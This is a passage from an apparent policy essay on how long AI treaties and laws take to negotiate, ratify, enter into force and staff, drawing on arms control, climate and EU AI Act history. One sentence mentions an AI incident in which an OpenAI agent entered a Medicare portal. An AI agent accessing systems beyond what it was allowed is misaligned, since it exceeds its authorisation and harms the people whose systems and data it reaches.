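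Opening positions are also not always sincere. According to Bennett, the United States said during the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations that it was open to on-site inspections, although it disliked the idea, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted to criticise the refusal. When the Soviet Union accepted, the American delegation had to retreat from its position, which slowed the talks on inspection. A government that proposes strict inspection of AI data centres for the same reason could be similarly embarrassed if its rival agrees.

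A government's position is often a compromise among its own departments. Bennett's interviewees said that reaching that compromise can take at least as much negotiation as the treaty itself. Responsibility for AI is divided in both Washington and Beijing, which would slow the talks after they open as well as delay their start.

The longer talks last, the more likely the people and the politics are to change. In some of the negotiations Bennett describes, new diplomats did not know why their country had contested a provision, because their predecessors had been using it to gain concessions on a different subject. Bennett thinks such turnover is the main reason shorter negotiations succeed more often. Easy subjects probably also lead to short negotiations, so the correlation does not prove that a deadline would help. But any negotiation that lasts four years will include a US presidential election,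 and the Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue after the most recent one.

Drafting seems to account for little of the delay. Negotiators reuse procedural wording that worked before. For example, the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions have almost identical wording in most of their articles. Technical questions, such as what an inspector can measure, take longer to settle, and AI might help with those. Otherwise, the evidence mostly suggests that the delay comes from getting consent, both between governments and within them.

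### Why governments hold out longer over lasting agreements

Two governments that would both gain from a deal can still go years without one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) explains this by dividing cooperation into two phases, in which the parties first bargain over the terms and then live under them. Earlier theorists had concentrated on the second phase, treating it as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which cheating is the better choice in any single round but cooperation can be better over many. They concluded that a long shared future makes cooperation more likely, because a cheat risks losing many years of benefits. Fearon points out that a long future also makes good terms more valuable, which gives each side more reason to hold out for them.

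Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 points a year to a government. By holding out for a year, the government loses 10 points but has a 50% chance of obtaining terms worth 12 points a year instead. If the deal will last five years, the expected gain from waiting is 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5 points, which is less than the 10 points lost, so the government should sign now. If the deal will last thirty years, the expected gain is 30 points, so it should wait. If the other government makes the same calculation, neither signs.

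Fearon argues that this helps explain costly standoffs in trade and arms control, including the arms competition of the early Cold War. It also implies that temporary agreements should be quicker to negotiate. Bearce and colleagues tested this in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2015), using a random sample of agreements from different issue areas. Agreements with no fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements.

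The end-date clause may not explain all of that difference. Governments may put end dates mainly on agreements about minor matters, which they would have settled quickly anyway. Random sampling does not solve this problem, because governments still chose which agreements would have an end date.

An end date might nevertheless suit an AI treaty better than it would most other treaties. Training methods change so fast that a limit written for today's models could be useless within five years, so the parties would lose less by letting it lapse. But they would then have to negotiate again, possibly after one of them had gained a decisive lead. And if both expect to renew the treaty routinely, the original terms matter almost as much as permanent ones would, so both again have an incentive to hold out for better terms.

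### Guest's forecast for an agreement on AI training

The limits on training runs Guest considered would involve intrusive checks, making them much more demanding than an incident channel. To estimate how long they would take to negotiate, he averaged the negotiation times within each of five groups of past agreements, then weighted each group by how relevant he thought it was.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean, years | Period measured |
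|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | first written proposal to signature |
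| Those in the previous row that concern security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | first written proposal to signature |

The weighted mean is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 4.54 years,

which Guest rounds to 4.5. The safeguards agreements contribute 1.88 of those years, or about 40%. These are the agreements by which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Without them, the other four groups sum to 2.66 years on 80% of the weight, which gives a mean of 2.66/0.8 = 3.3 years.

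There is a good case for leaving these agreements out, because their times are counted from when a country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether or not anyone has begun to negotiate, and continue past signature until the agreement takes legal force. But this is the only group made up entirely of inspection agreements, and inspection would be among the hardest parts of the agreement Guest has in mind. Halving the group's weight and raising the others in proportion gives 3.9 years.

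Guest's own estimate is four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight. With a doubling every four months, that is twelve doublings, with an interval of six to 24. His estimate is half a year below the historical average of 4.5 years, but the actual reduction is larger because the two periods start at different points. His four years begin at the risk awareness moment and so include the months before formal talks open, which most of his historical figures leave out.

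### Whether fear would speed up the talks

Guest expected faster talks mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. This fits Fearon's argument. If the loss from a year's delay in the thirty-year deal rises from 10 points to 40, waiting for a gain of 30 is no longer worthwhile, and both governments should sign.

But both governments have to be afraid. If only one is, the other can expect it to give way. If this raises the calmer government's chance of better terms from 50% to 90%, its expected gain from waiting is 0.9 × 2 × 30 = 54 points, against a loss of 10, so it has more reason to hold out than before. Guest was about 70% confident that serious concern among American policy elites would be followed within a year by the same concern in China. Even a year in which only one side is afraid is ample time for hard bargaining.

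Guest also recognised that worried leaders might go slowly on purpose, to keep their options open while they learn which safety measures work best. This motive may matter more for an agreement on AI than it did for agreements on missiles, because researchers still understand AI poorly.

Guest's historical averages may already reflect how fear speeds up negotiations. Bennett found that the great majority of successful arms control treaties followed a disaster or responded to an imminent threat. If the same is true of the treaties in Guest's nuclear and security groups, subtracting more time for fear counts its effect twice.

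Formal talks on banning chemical weapons began in 1984, during the Iran-Iraq War, and negotiators finished the text in 1992. The use of chemical weapons in that war strengthened support for a treaty, but political change in the Soviet Union did more to break the deadlock. Bennett reports that many participants had expected the talks to fail until Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms led to Soviet concessions on definitions and inspection.

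Four years is still a reasonable central estimate, though not quite for the reasons Guest gives. The safeguards agreements probably make his historical average too high. But his allowance for fear is probably too generous, and his data, like those in the trade studies, leave out failed talks. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has good enough data to say which is larger.

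### The fast agreements of 1963 and 1986

Some treaties took much less than four years. Bennett compiled a database of ten arms control treaties, chosen partly for their success, with the dates of the formal talks and the work before them.

| Treaty | Earlier work from | Formal talks | Length, years | Verification system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1950s | 1962–1963 | about 1 | no |
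| Outer Space Treaty | 1957 | 1965–1966 | 2 | no |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965–1968 | 3 | yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1960s | 1969–1972 | 3 | no |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1960s | 1984–1992 | 8 | yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1950s | 1993–1996 | 2 to 3 | yes |
| Landmine convention | early 1990s | 1996–1997 | 1 | no |
| Cluster munitions convention | early 2000s | 2007–2008 | 1 | no |
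| New START (US–Russian nuclear limits) | mid-2000s | 2009–2010 | 1 | yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty | late 1990s | 2010–2013 | 3 | no |

The treaties with a verification system took about three and a half years to negotiate on average, and those without took less than two. Most of that gap comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without it, the average for treaties with verification falls to a little over two years. Bennett's interviews are stronger evidence for the pattern than these ten cases, and Bennett concludes that negotiators are far more likely to complete a text if it has no verification regime. New START took only about a year despite its detailed inspections, but Americans and Russians had already spent some fifteen years inspecting each other's nuclear forces under an earlier treaty, so they did not have to invent the methods.

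How long the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took to negotiate depends on where one starts counting. Bennett dates the formal talks from 1962 and counts fourteen rounds before the treaty's adoption on 5 August 1963. (One of Bennett's tables also dates the first suggestion of the treaty to 1963, which cannot be right if talks began the year before.) But American, Soviet and British negotiators had been discussing a test ban in Geneva since October 1958. The final talks in Moscow, in July 1963, took less than two weeks, but they followed almost five years of earlier talks, so the treaty is not an example of rival powers agreeing on arms control in a fortnight.

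Those talks had stalled over inspection. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but in the early 1960s they could easily mistake an underground test for an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow. The treaty avoided the dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water while leaving underground tests legal. It has five articles and no verification system of its own.

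The treaty gives Guest's assumption some support, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments less than a year before. But even then, they agreed only on the part of a test ban that needed no inspectors. The treaty also has no end date, which by Fearon's argument should have made each side hold out longer. Perhaps this mattered less because a party can withdraw on three months' notice, and because banning the same tests for everyone left few gains to divide.

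The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was faster still. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and had a draft by 15 August. The IAEA's member states adopted it on 26 September, five months after the accident, and it took effect a month later. The time horizon doubles slightly more than once in five months.

The experts could build on guidelines for reporting radioactive releases that cross borders, which the IAEA had published in January 1985, more than a year before the Chernobyl accident. Governments had not made the guidelines binding, and the accident gave them a reason to do so. The duty was also modest: a state must promptly notify others of an accident whose radiation could affect them. No inspections are needed, because fallout eventually reveals an accident that a government has not reported. A Swedish nuclear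 power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident.

The alert channel that the United States and China are discussing would give governments obligations similar to those in the 1986 convention, so a written agreement on notification might also take months rather than years. But negotiators do not yet have guidelines to start from, and an AI incident leaves no fallout for other countries to detect. If OpenAI had never reported that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, the Australian government might not have found out. Each country would therefore have to trust the other's reports more than Chernobyl's neighbours had to trust Soviet ones.

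A limit on training runs is closer to the underground test ban. Bennett lists AI among the technologies that may prove hardest to control by treaty, because its civilian and military uses are closely entangled. Inspectors need extensive access to tell the two apart, and that access exposes secrets a government wants to protect. Negotiators took another 33 years, until 1996, to complete a text that banned underground nuclear tests. Verification was one obstacle, but for much of that time the governments with the largest arsenals also wanted to keep testing.

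## From an agreed text to a binding rule

When negotiators finish a treaty or legislators pass a law, the text usually binds nobody yet. Governments still have to ratify a treaty, and a law may give companies two or three years to prepare before its duties apply. Some texts never become binding, because a government changes or because opponents use the delay to defeat them.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

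A government that signs a treaty announces that it supports the text and intends to seek approval at home. In the United States, ratification then requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Most treaties with many parties also take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is only obliged to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), describes this as less than a full legal commitment but more than a political gesture. Lawyers could argue for years about whether one oversized training run defeats the purpose of a treaty that limits such runs. A government can also end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States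 did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

| Agreement | Text signed or adopted | In force | Months | Consent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 | the three governments that negotiated it |
| INF Treaty (US–Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles) | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 | both parties |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 | both parties |
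| Paris Agreement on climate change | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | December 1997 | February 2005 | 86 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
| Council of Europe AI convention | May 2024 | not by 23 October 2026 | over 29 | five signatories, including three Council of Europe members |
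| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | not by late 2026 | over 360 | 44 named states |

Guest expected a US–China agreement on AI training to take effect within about six months of signature, which fits the first three rows. But those rows include only treaties that both sides ratified. The American and Soviet leaders signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms in June 1979, but it never came into force because President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later. START II, signed in 1993, never came into force either. Six months is a fair guess if both governments still want the treaty after they sign it.

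### How a threshold can become a veto

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the Kyoto Protocol to illustrate how slowly governments create new international institutions. They say it took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, although the second period was closer to seven.

Much of that delay came from the 55% rule. The United States produced 36.1% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions and Russia 17.4%. When President Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9%, or 46.5% without Russia, so Russia now had a veto. The protocol had its 55 parties by May 2002 but did not reach 55% of emissions until Russia ratified in November 2004. Six months before that, the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. As at the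 Conference on Disarmament, a state whose consent was required could ask for something unrelated.

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, also left the detailed rules on emissions trading and compliance open. Governments did not settle them until late 2001, and some were reluctant to ratify before they knew the rules. Leaving hard questions for later makes a negotiation look shorter, but moves part of it into the ratification stage.

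The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until it is ratified by all 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the talks. If each had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would do so would be 0.95^44, or about 10%. At 99% each, it would be 64%. Governments' decisions are not independent in practice, and this can lower the chance further, since one refusal gives others a reason to wait. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour when it needed 67. China has signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

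The negotiators chose such a demanding rule because a test ban without the states most likely to test would have restrained mainly states that had no plans to test. An AI treaty poses the same problem with fewer states, since it would need both the United States and China. A sensible threshold would name only the states whose absence would make the treaty pointless. That list may be short today, but it would grow with each new country that learns to train frontier models.

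A treaty can influence behaviour without being in force. In the 25 years after the test-ban treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of them had signed it. The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint, as the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. The parties also set up a preparatory organisation that began building the monitoring system without waiting for entry into force.

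### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI has still not taken effect, more than two years after its text was agreed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026 there were 21 signatories, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

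According to the Council of Europe, the convention will enter into force after five ratifications and a three-month wait, on the first day of the following month. At least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If four more ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, almost three years after its adoption.

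Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting human rights in AI as soon as it signs, and ratifying would add little. Entry into force would also create a Conference of the Parties that could interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out. Some governments may want more freedom than this would leave them, especially if their competitors have not accepted similar duties.

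Jimoh also gives a procedural explanation, which is that ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultations between ministries, a legal review and new domestic rules. The EU's experience supports this explanation, because it could rely mostly on its existing AI Act and became the first to ratify. Its parliament gave consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even so, the EU took 20 months from signature to ratification, enough time for five doublings of the time horizon at four months each. Norway had not ratified two years after signing, but its delay is harder to explain as empty signalling, because it signed on the first day and volunteered to apply the convention's principles to private companies.

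Ratification of the convention has not been quick, even though its obligations are weak. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect. Governments may be in no hurry because ratifying it would change little. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents also imposed a modest duty, but it needed only three ratifications to enter into force, and Chernobyl had just shown why it mattered.

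### Executive agreements

American presidents often avoid the Senate by using executive agreements, which are binding under international law but don't need a two-thirds vote. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a clear example. Its threshold for entry into force resembled Kyoto's, yet it took effect in under eleven months, four days before the 2016 US presidential election. If it had taken as long as Kyoto, President Trump would have taken office years before it came into force.

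Avoiding a Senate vote weakened the text of the Paris Agreement. Cihon and colleagues recount that negotiators expected trouble in the Senate and therefore chose a system of "pledge and review" with few legal obligations, so that the United States could join on the president's approval alone. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers found a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies and insisted on changing it to "should".

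A later president can withdraw from an international agreement that an earlier one joined without a Senate vote. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. An executive agreement to limit AI training would commit the US government, but the government would still need authority under domestic law to make private companies comply. If Congress had not already granted that authority, the president would need Congress to pass a law, even though the agreement itself had not required a Senate vote.

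Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress might be easier to win than the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, by ordinary majorities. It took effect in October 1972, a little over four months after signature. The agreement ran for only five years, which probably made it easier to accept.

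### Provisional application

Governments can also agree to apply a treaty before they ratify it. Negotiators in the 1947 trade round completed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade on 30 October, and eight governments began to apply it provisionally on 1 January 1948. They had meant it to last until a new International Trade Organization took over, but the US Congress never approved that organisation. The provisional agreement remained in use until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

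To start so quickly, the governments promised to follow many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. They could also leave on 60 days' notice. Both concessions would weaken an agreement on AI. A country with permissive laws would have little to change, and a developer could finish preparing for a forbidden training run during the notice period.

Governments may also hesitate to apply treaties provisionally after what happened to Russia. It signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators nevertheless ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, on the ground that the treaty had applied provisionally. Parliaments that know of the case might want to vote before a treaty applies.

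### Tacit acceptance of amendments

An AI treaty would need frequent amendment. Most proposals regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetical steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to train an equally capable model, so any fixed threshold will let through increasingly dangerous models. One proposal has the parties review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers suggest every couple of months. If every revision needed a new round of ratifications, the threshold would nearly always be out of date.

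Shipping regulators faced a slower version of this problem. Under the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, an amendment came into force only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none got enough acceptances. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objecting parties' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it was in force by July 2004.

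Tacit acceptance lets governments be bound without actively consenting, so they tend to allow it only for matters they consider technical. They probably would not consider a computation threshold technical, because lowering it could stop a particular company's next model. The procedure also cannot be used until the original treaty is in force, and it is still slow relative to AI progress. The shipping convention normally requires at least a year for objections and another six months before an amendment takes effect. Eighteen months is four and a half doublings at the four-month rate. To revise a threshold every couple of months, the parties would have to let a technical body set the number, giving up more control than governments did under the shipping convention.

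### Political commitments and the White House Accord

The quickest way to avoid ratification is to promise something without making it legally binding. One example is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

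The Accord sets out four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor check them too, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore comply after very different audits.

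The signatories of Trump's AI safety pact "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates binding security agreements with companies, and a former CFIUS official argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a CFIUS lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can ever show that a company has broken such a promise. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

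This is a strong criticism of the text, but it applies less fully to the arrangement because the parties added dates afterwards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees also "will aim" to review compliance by that date. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor.

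A political commitment also has a governance lag. The signatories set a deadline of 93 days after the signing for auditors and 124 days for internal standards, which is about one doubling. No treaty with comparable content could have started so soon. But companies can abandon the commitment just as quickly, and the Accord does not apply to developers that did not sign. Its text leaves room for lawmakers to put the measures into legislation later. That work could be shorter after months of voluntary practice, because auditors would already have tried out their methods. The Accord would lengthen the lag, however, if legislators took it as a reason not to pass a law.

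### The EU AI Act and its postponement

A law needs no ratification abroad, but its duties often start long after it passes. The EU's AI Act, for example, took effect in stages, starting with the simplest duties.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | the European Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | negotiators for the Parliament and member states reach a deal |
| June 2024 | the Parliament and member states complete adoption |
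| August 2024 | the Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | bans on certain uses apply |
| August 2025 | duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | the amending Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | original date for most high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | new date for those duties |

Companies and public bodies use high-risk systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit decisions and policing. Under the original schedule, the developers and users of these systems had just over five years from the proposal to the start of most duties. The Omnibus arrived six days before those duties were due to start and extends the period to more than six and a half years. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus also moves the date for AI inside already regulated products to August 2028.

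Part of the original delay improved the law. The Commission's proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, while legislators were still negotiating, so they were able to add a chapter on such models before the law passed. A faster legislature would have had to reopen the law to add those rules.

The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were not ready. Many of the Act's duties are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies write the detailed requirements that engineers need to apply these duties to their products. A company that follows a standard the Commission has approved for this purpose is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. Otherwise, the company has to interpret the law itself and defend its interpretation to a regulator.

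The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. But the first draft did not reach public consultation until October 2025. National bodies then comment, the drafters revise, members vote and the Commission checks the result. To save time, the two bodies decided that a draft could skip the final vote if the consultation went well, which removes the last opportunity to object.

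Standards are slow to develop partly because national delegations and companies must reach consensus, and partly because the science is missing. Scholefield and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to build AI evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Committees therefore don't yet have such a method to standardise.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, did start on time, with the help of a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. They missed their own deadline by about ten weeks but finished three weeks before the duties applied. They could work faster because they did not need formal consensus, but the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since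 asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents. The duties are therefore in use, while the Act's older rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply.

Late standards explain only part of the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties. The late standards gave the companies a valid reason to ask. However, the Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications in that case, which would have kept the law closer to schedule, though with less advice from experts.

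The Omnibus also postponed duties that hardly depend on technical standards. For example, public bodies and some companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. They need a template from the Commission for this, but officials had also used up their preparation time. According to Uuk, the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft in November 2026. If the duty had applied in August, public bodies and companies would have had to begin without the template.

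Postponement can permanently exempt some systems. Under the original Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began would be subject to them only if their developers later changed the design significantly. Delaying the start by sixteen months gives companies that much longer to release systems under this exemption.

### How a transition period helps a rule's opponents

Legislators took 38 months to pass the AI Act and about eight to postpone its central duties. The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule even faster. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups, with different limits on how many advanced AI chips American firms could export to each, and restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies had 120 days before most requirements applied. Nvidia,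 whose chips the rule covered, campaigned against it. In May the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that the announcement came two days before the effective date and that the department said the rule would have stifled innovation.

A shorter transition might not have saved the rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their largest training runs, had been in effect for more than a year when Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Both measures rested on presidential authority, and the next president disagreed with both.

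What matters is whether a rule becomes harder to undo once it applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents have a 2% chance each month of overturning a rule before it applies and a 0.5% chance afterwards, because by then companies have paid for compliance and regulators can point to results. With a transition of 24 months, the chance that the rule is still alive after five years is

0.98^24 × 0.995^36 ≈ 0.51.

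With a six-month transition, the rule's chance of survival is 0.98^6 × 0.995^54, or about 0.68. If the monthly risk were the same during and after the transition, the length of the transition would not affect that chance, although a longer one would leave less time for the rule to do any good. The Diffusion Rule fits this constant-risk case better than the case where risk falls after the transition. The high-risk duties may fit the falling-risk case, since companies that had already certified their products would have had less reason to ask for a pause.

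Opponents can use a delay before signature in the same way. In May 2026 Trump postponed the signing ceremony for his order on early government access to AI models. He signed a new version less than two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). By then the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, 2026, *Trump signs AI order after delay*). Politico called this a victory for the industry. A delay of days was enough to change the order because it needed only one person's signature.

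A more sympathetic government can also take office during a delay. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU responded by renewing its push for a global AI agreement. The Democrats' win gives such an agreement limited help, because only the president can ratify a treaty for the United States, and their Senate majority is well short of the two-thirds needed to approve one.

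### Why rules have transition periods

A rule that applied on the day it passed would often fail, because companies would have to stop selling products they had designed under the old law or break the new one, and regulators would have to enforce duties for which they had written no guidance. Small firms would probably suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers to interpret a vague duty at short notice. A transition period also gives legislators a chance to correct mistakes before they affect anyone.

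Sometimes a rule can pass only if it includes a transition period. A company or a member state that would fight an immediate duty may accept one that starts in three years. Supporters must then choose between a late rule and no rule, and the late one can be worth having even if there is a fair chance that somebody will overturn it before it takes effect.

These arguments justify different periods for different duties. Redesigning a medical device and having it certified can take years, while a developer that already keeps records of its test runs can start reporting serious incidents within weeks. The EU partly recognised this by applying its bans after six months and its most complicated product rules after three years. The developers of the fastest-changing AI systems also have the most money and staff to comply quickly, so a law on frontier models can reasonably allow them less time than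 the AI Act allowed the makers of lifts and medical devices.

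## Building an institution that can do the work

Somebody still has to apply a rule after it takes effect. Before a new institution can do this, it needs a legal mandate, a budget, a headquarters, a head and rules for making decisions. An inspectorate also needs the right to enter the places it inspects and a technical method for finding out what happens there.

Some steps in setting up an institution depend on each other. Under the IAEA's Statute, the General Conference could approve a budget only after the Board of Governors had submitted one, but the Board could not exist until the Conference had elected some of its members. According to Fischer, a former senior official who wrote the agency's official history, in October 1957 the Conference met briefly to elect the missing members, the new Board endorsed the budget, and the Conference reconvened in special session to approve it.

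That puzzle took less than a month to solve, but the technical methods and access rights took years to work out. An institution can therefore exist in law long before it can do its job.

### From legal birth to the first inspection

The IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the test-ban organisation each began with a preparatory commission, a temporary body in which governments set up an institution before its founding treaty takes effect.

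| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text complete | October 1956 | September 1992 | September 1996 |
| Preparatory commission created | October 1956 | January 1993 | November 1996 |
| Treaty in force | July 1957 | April 1997 | not by late 2026 |
| First inspection | 1962 | June 1997 | impossible before entry into force |
| Months from text to first inspection | 62 to 74 | 57 | over 360 so far |
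| Months from entry into force to first inspection | 53 to 65 | 1 | not applicable |

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and Britain gave the State Department a first draft of the agency's Statute a year later. Eight Western countries and uranium producers worked on the text in 1955, intending to found the agency first and invite everyone else afterwards. The Soviet Union then agreed to join the talks. In early 1956 an enlarged group of twelve produced nearly the final version in eight weeks, and a conference of 82 countries approved it in 33 days. The group's rules for the conference helped by requiring a two-thirds majority for any amendment and leaving little time to propose one.

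Governments could also agree quickly because the Statute required little of them. A member's only legal obligation was to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept safeguards inspections only if it received the agency's help or requested them. The Statute gave inspectors strong rights, including access "at all times to all places and data", but in practice they had no sites to inspect.

Fischer, in *Looking back*, recalls that in 1957 and for several years afterwards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply nuclear material directly to other countries, under American safeguards, so that they could control who received it. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had its own safeguards system from 1958. The IAEA's Board met six or seven times that year, for a week each time, and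 spent many of those meetings quarrelling over which government should represent China and whether to admit East Germany.

The Board adopted its first safeguards rules in January 1961, and they covered only smaller reactors. The first inspection took place at a research reactor in Norway in 1962, about seventeen years after the American, British and Canadian leaders first publicly proposed safeguards in their declaration of November 1945 (Fischer 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*). Faster administration would have saved little of this time. India had opposed extensive safeguards since the drafting of the Statute, the Soviet Union had tried to limit the agency's responsibilities, and American and Soviet views began to converge only in 1963.

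The OPCW sent out its first inspectors on 1 June 1997, 33 days after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. They went to an American plant that was destroying chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997). (The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1997) gives the date as 4 June.) They could start so soon partly because the treaty already described the inspections in detail. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the treaty took twelve years to negotiate, including work before the formal talks of 1984.

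Counting from the finished text, however, the OPCW was only five to seventeen months faster than the IAEA. Most of its institution-building took place while governments were ratifying the treaty, so ratification, rather than institution-building, determined how long the process took.

### What preparatory commissions can settle early

The IAEA's commission had less than a year to set up the agency. Its staff worked seven days a week and moved in the summer of 1957 to temporary offices in a Vienna music academy. They could copy much from the UN, including financial regulations, rules of procedure and a formula for members' contributions. Fischer considers the first work programme their hardest task, because the Statute gave them only broad guidance. Under the programme, the agency was to prepare for safeguards and recruit inspectors, but the commission could not settle how safeguards would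 work because governments still disagreed.

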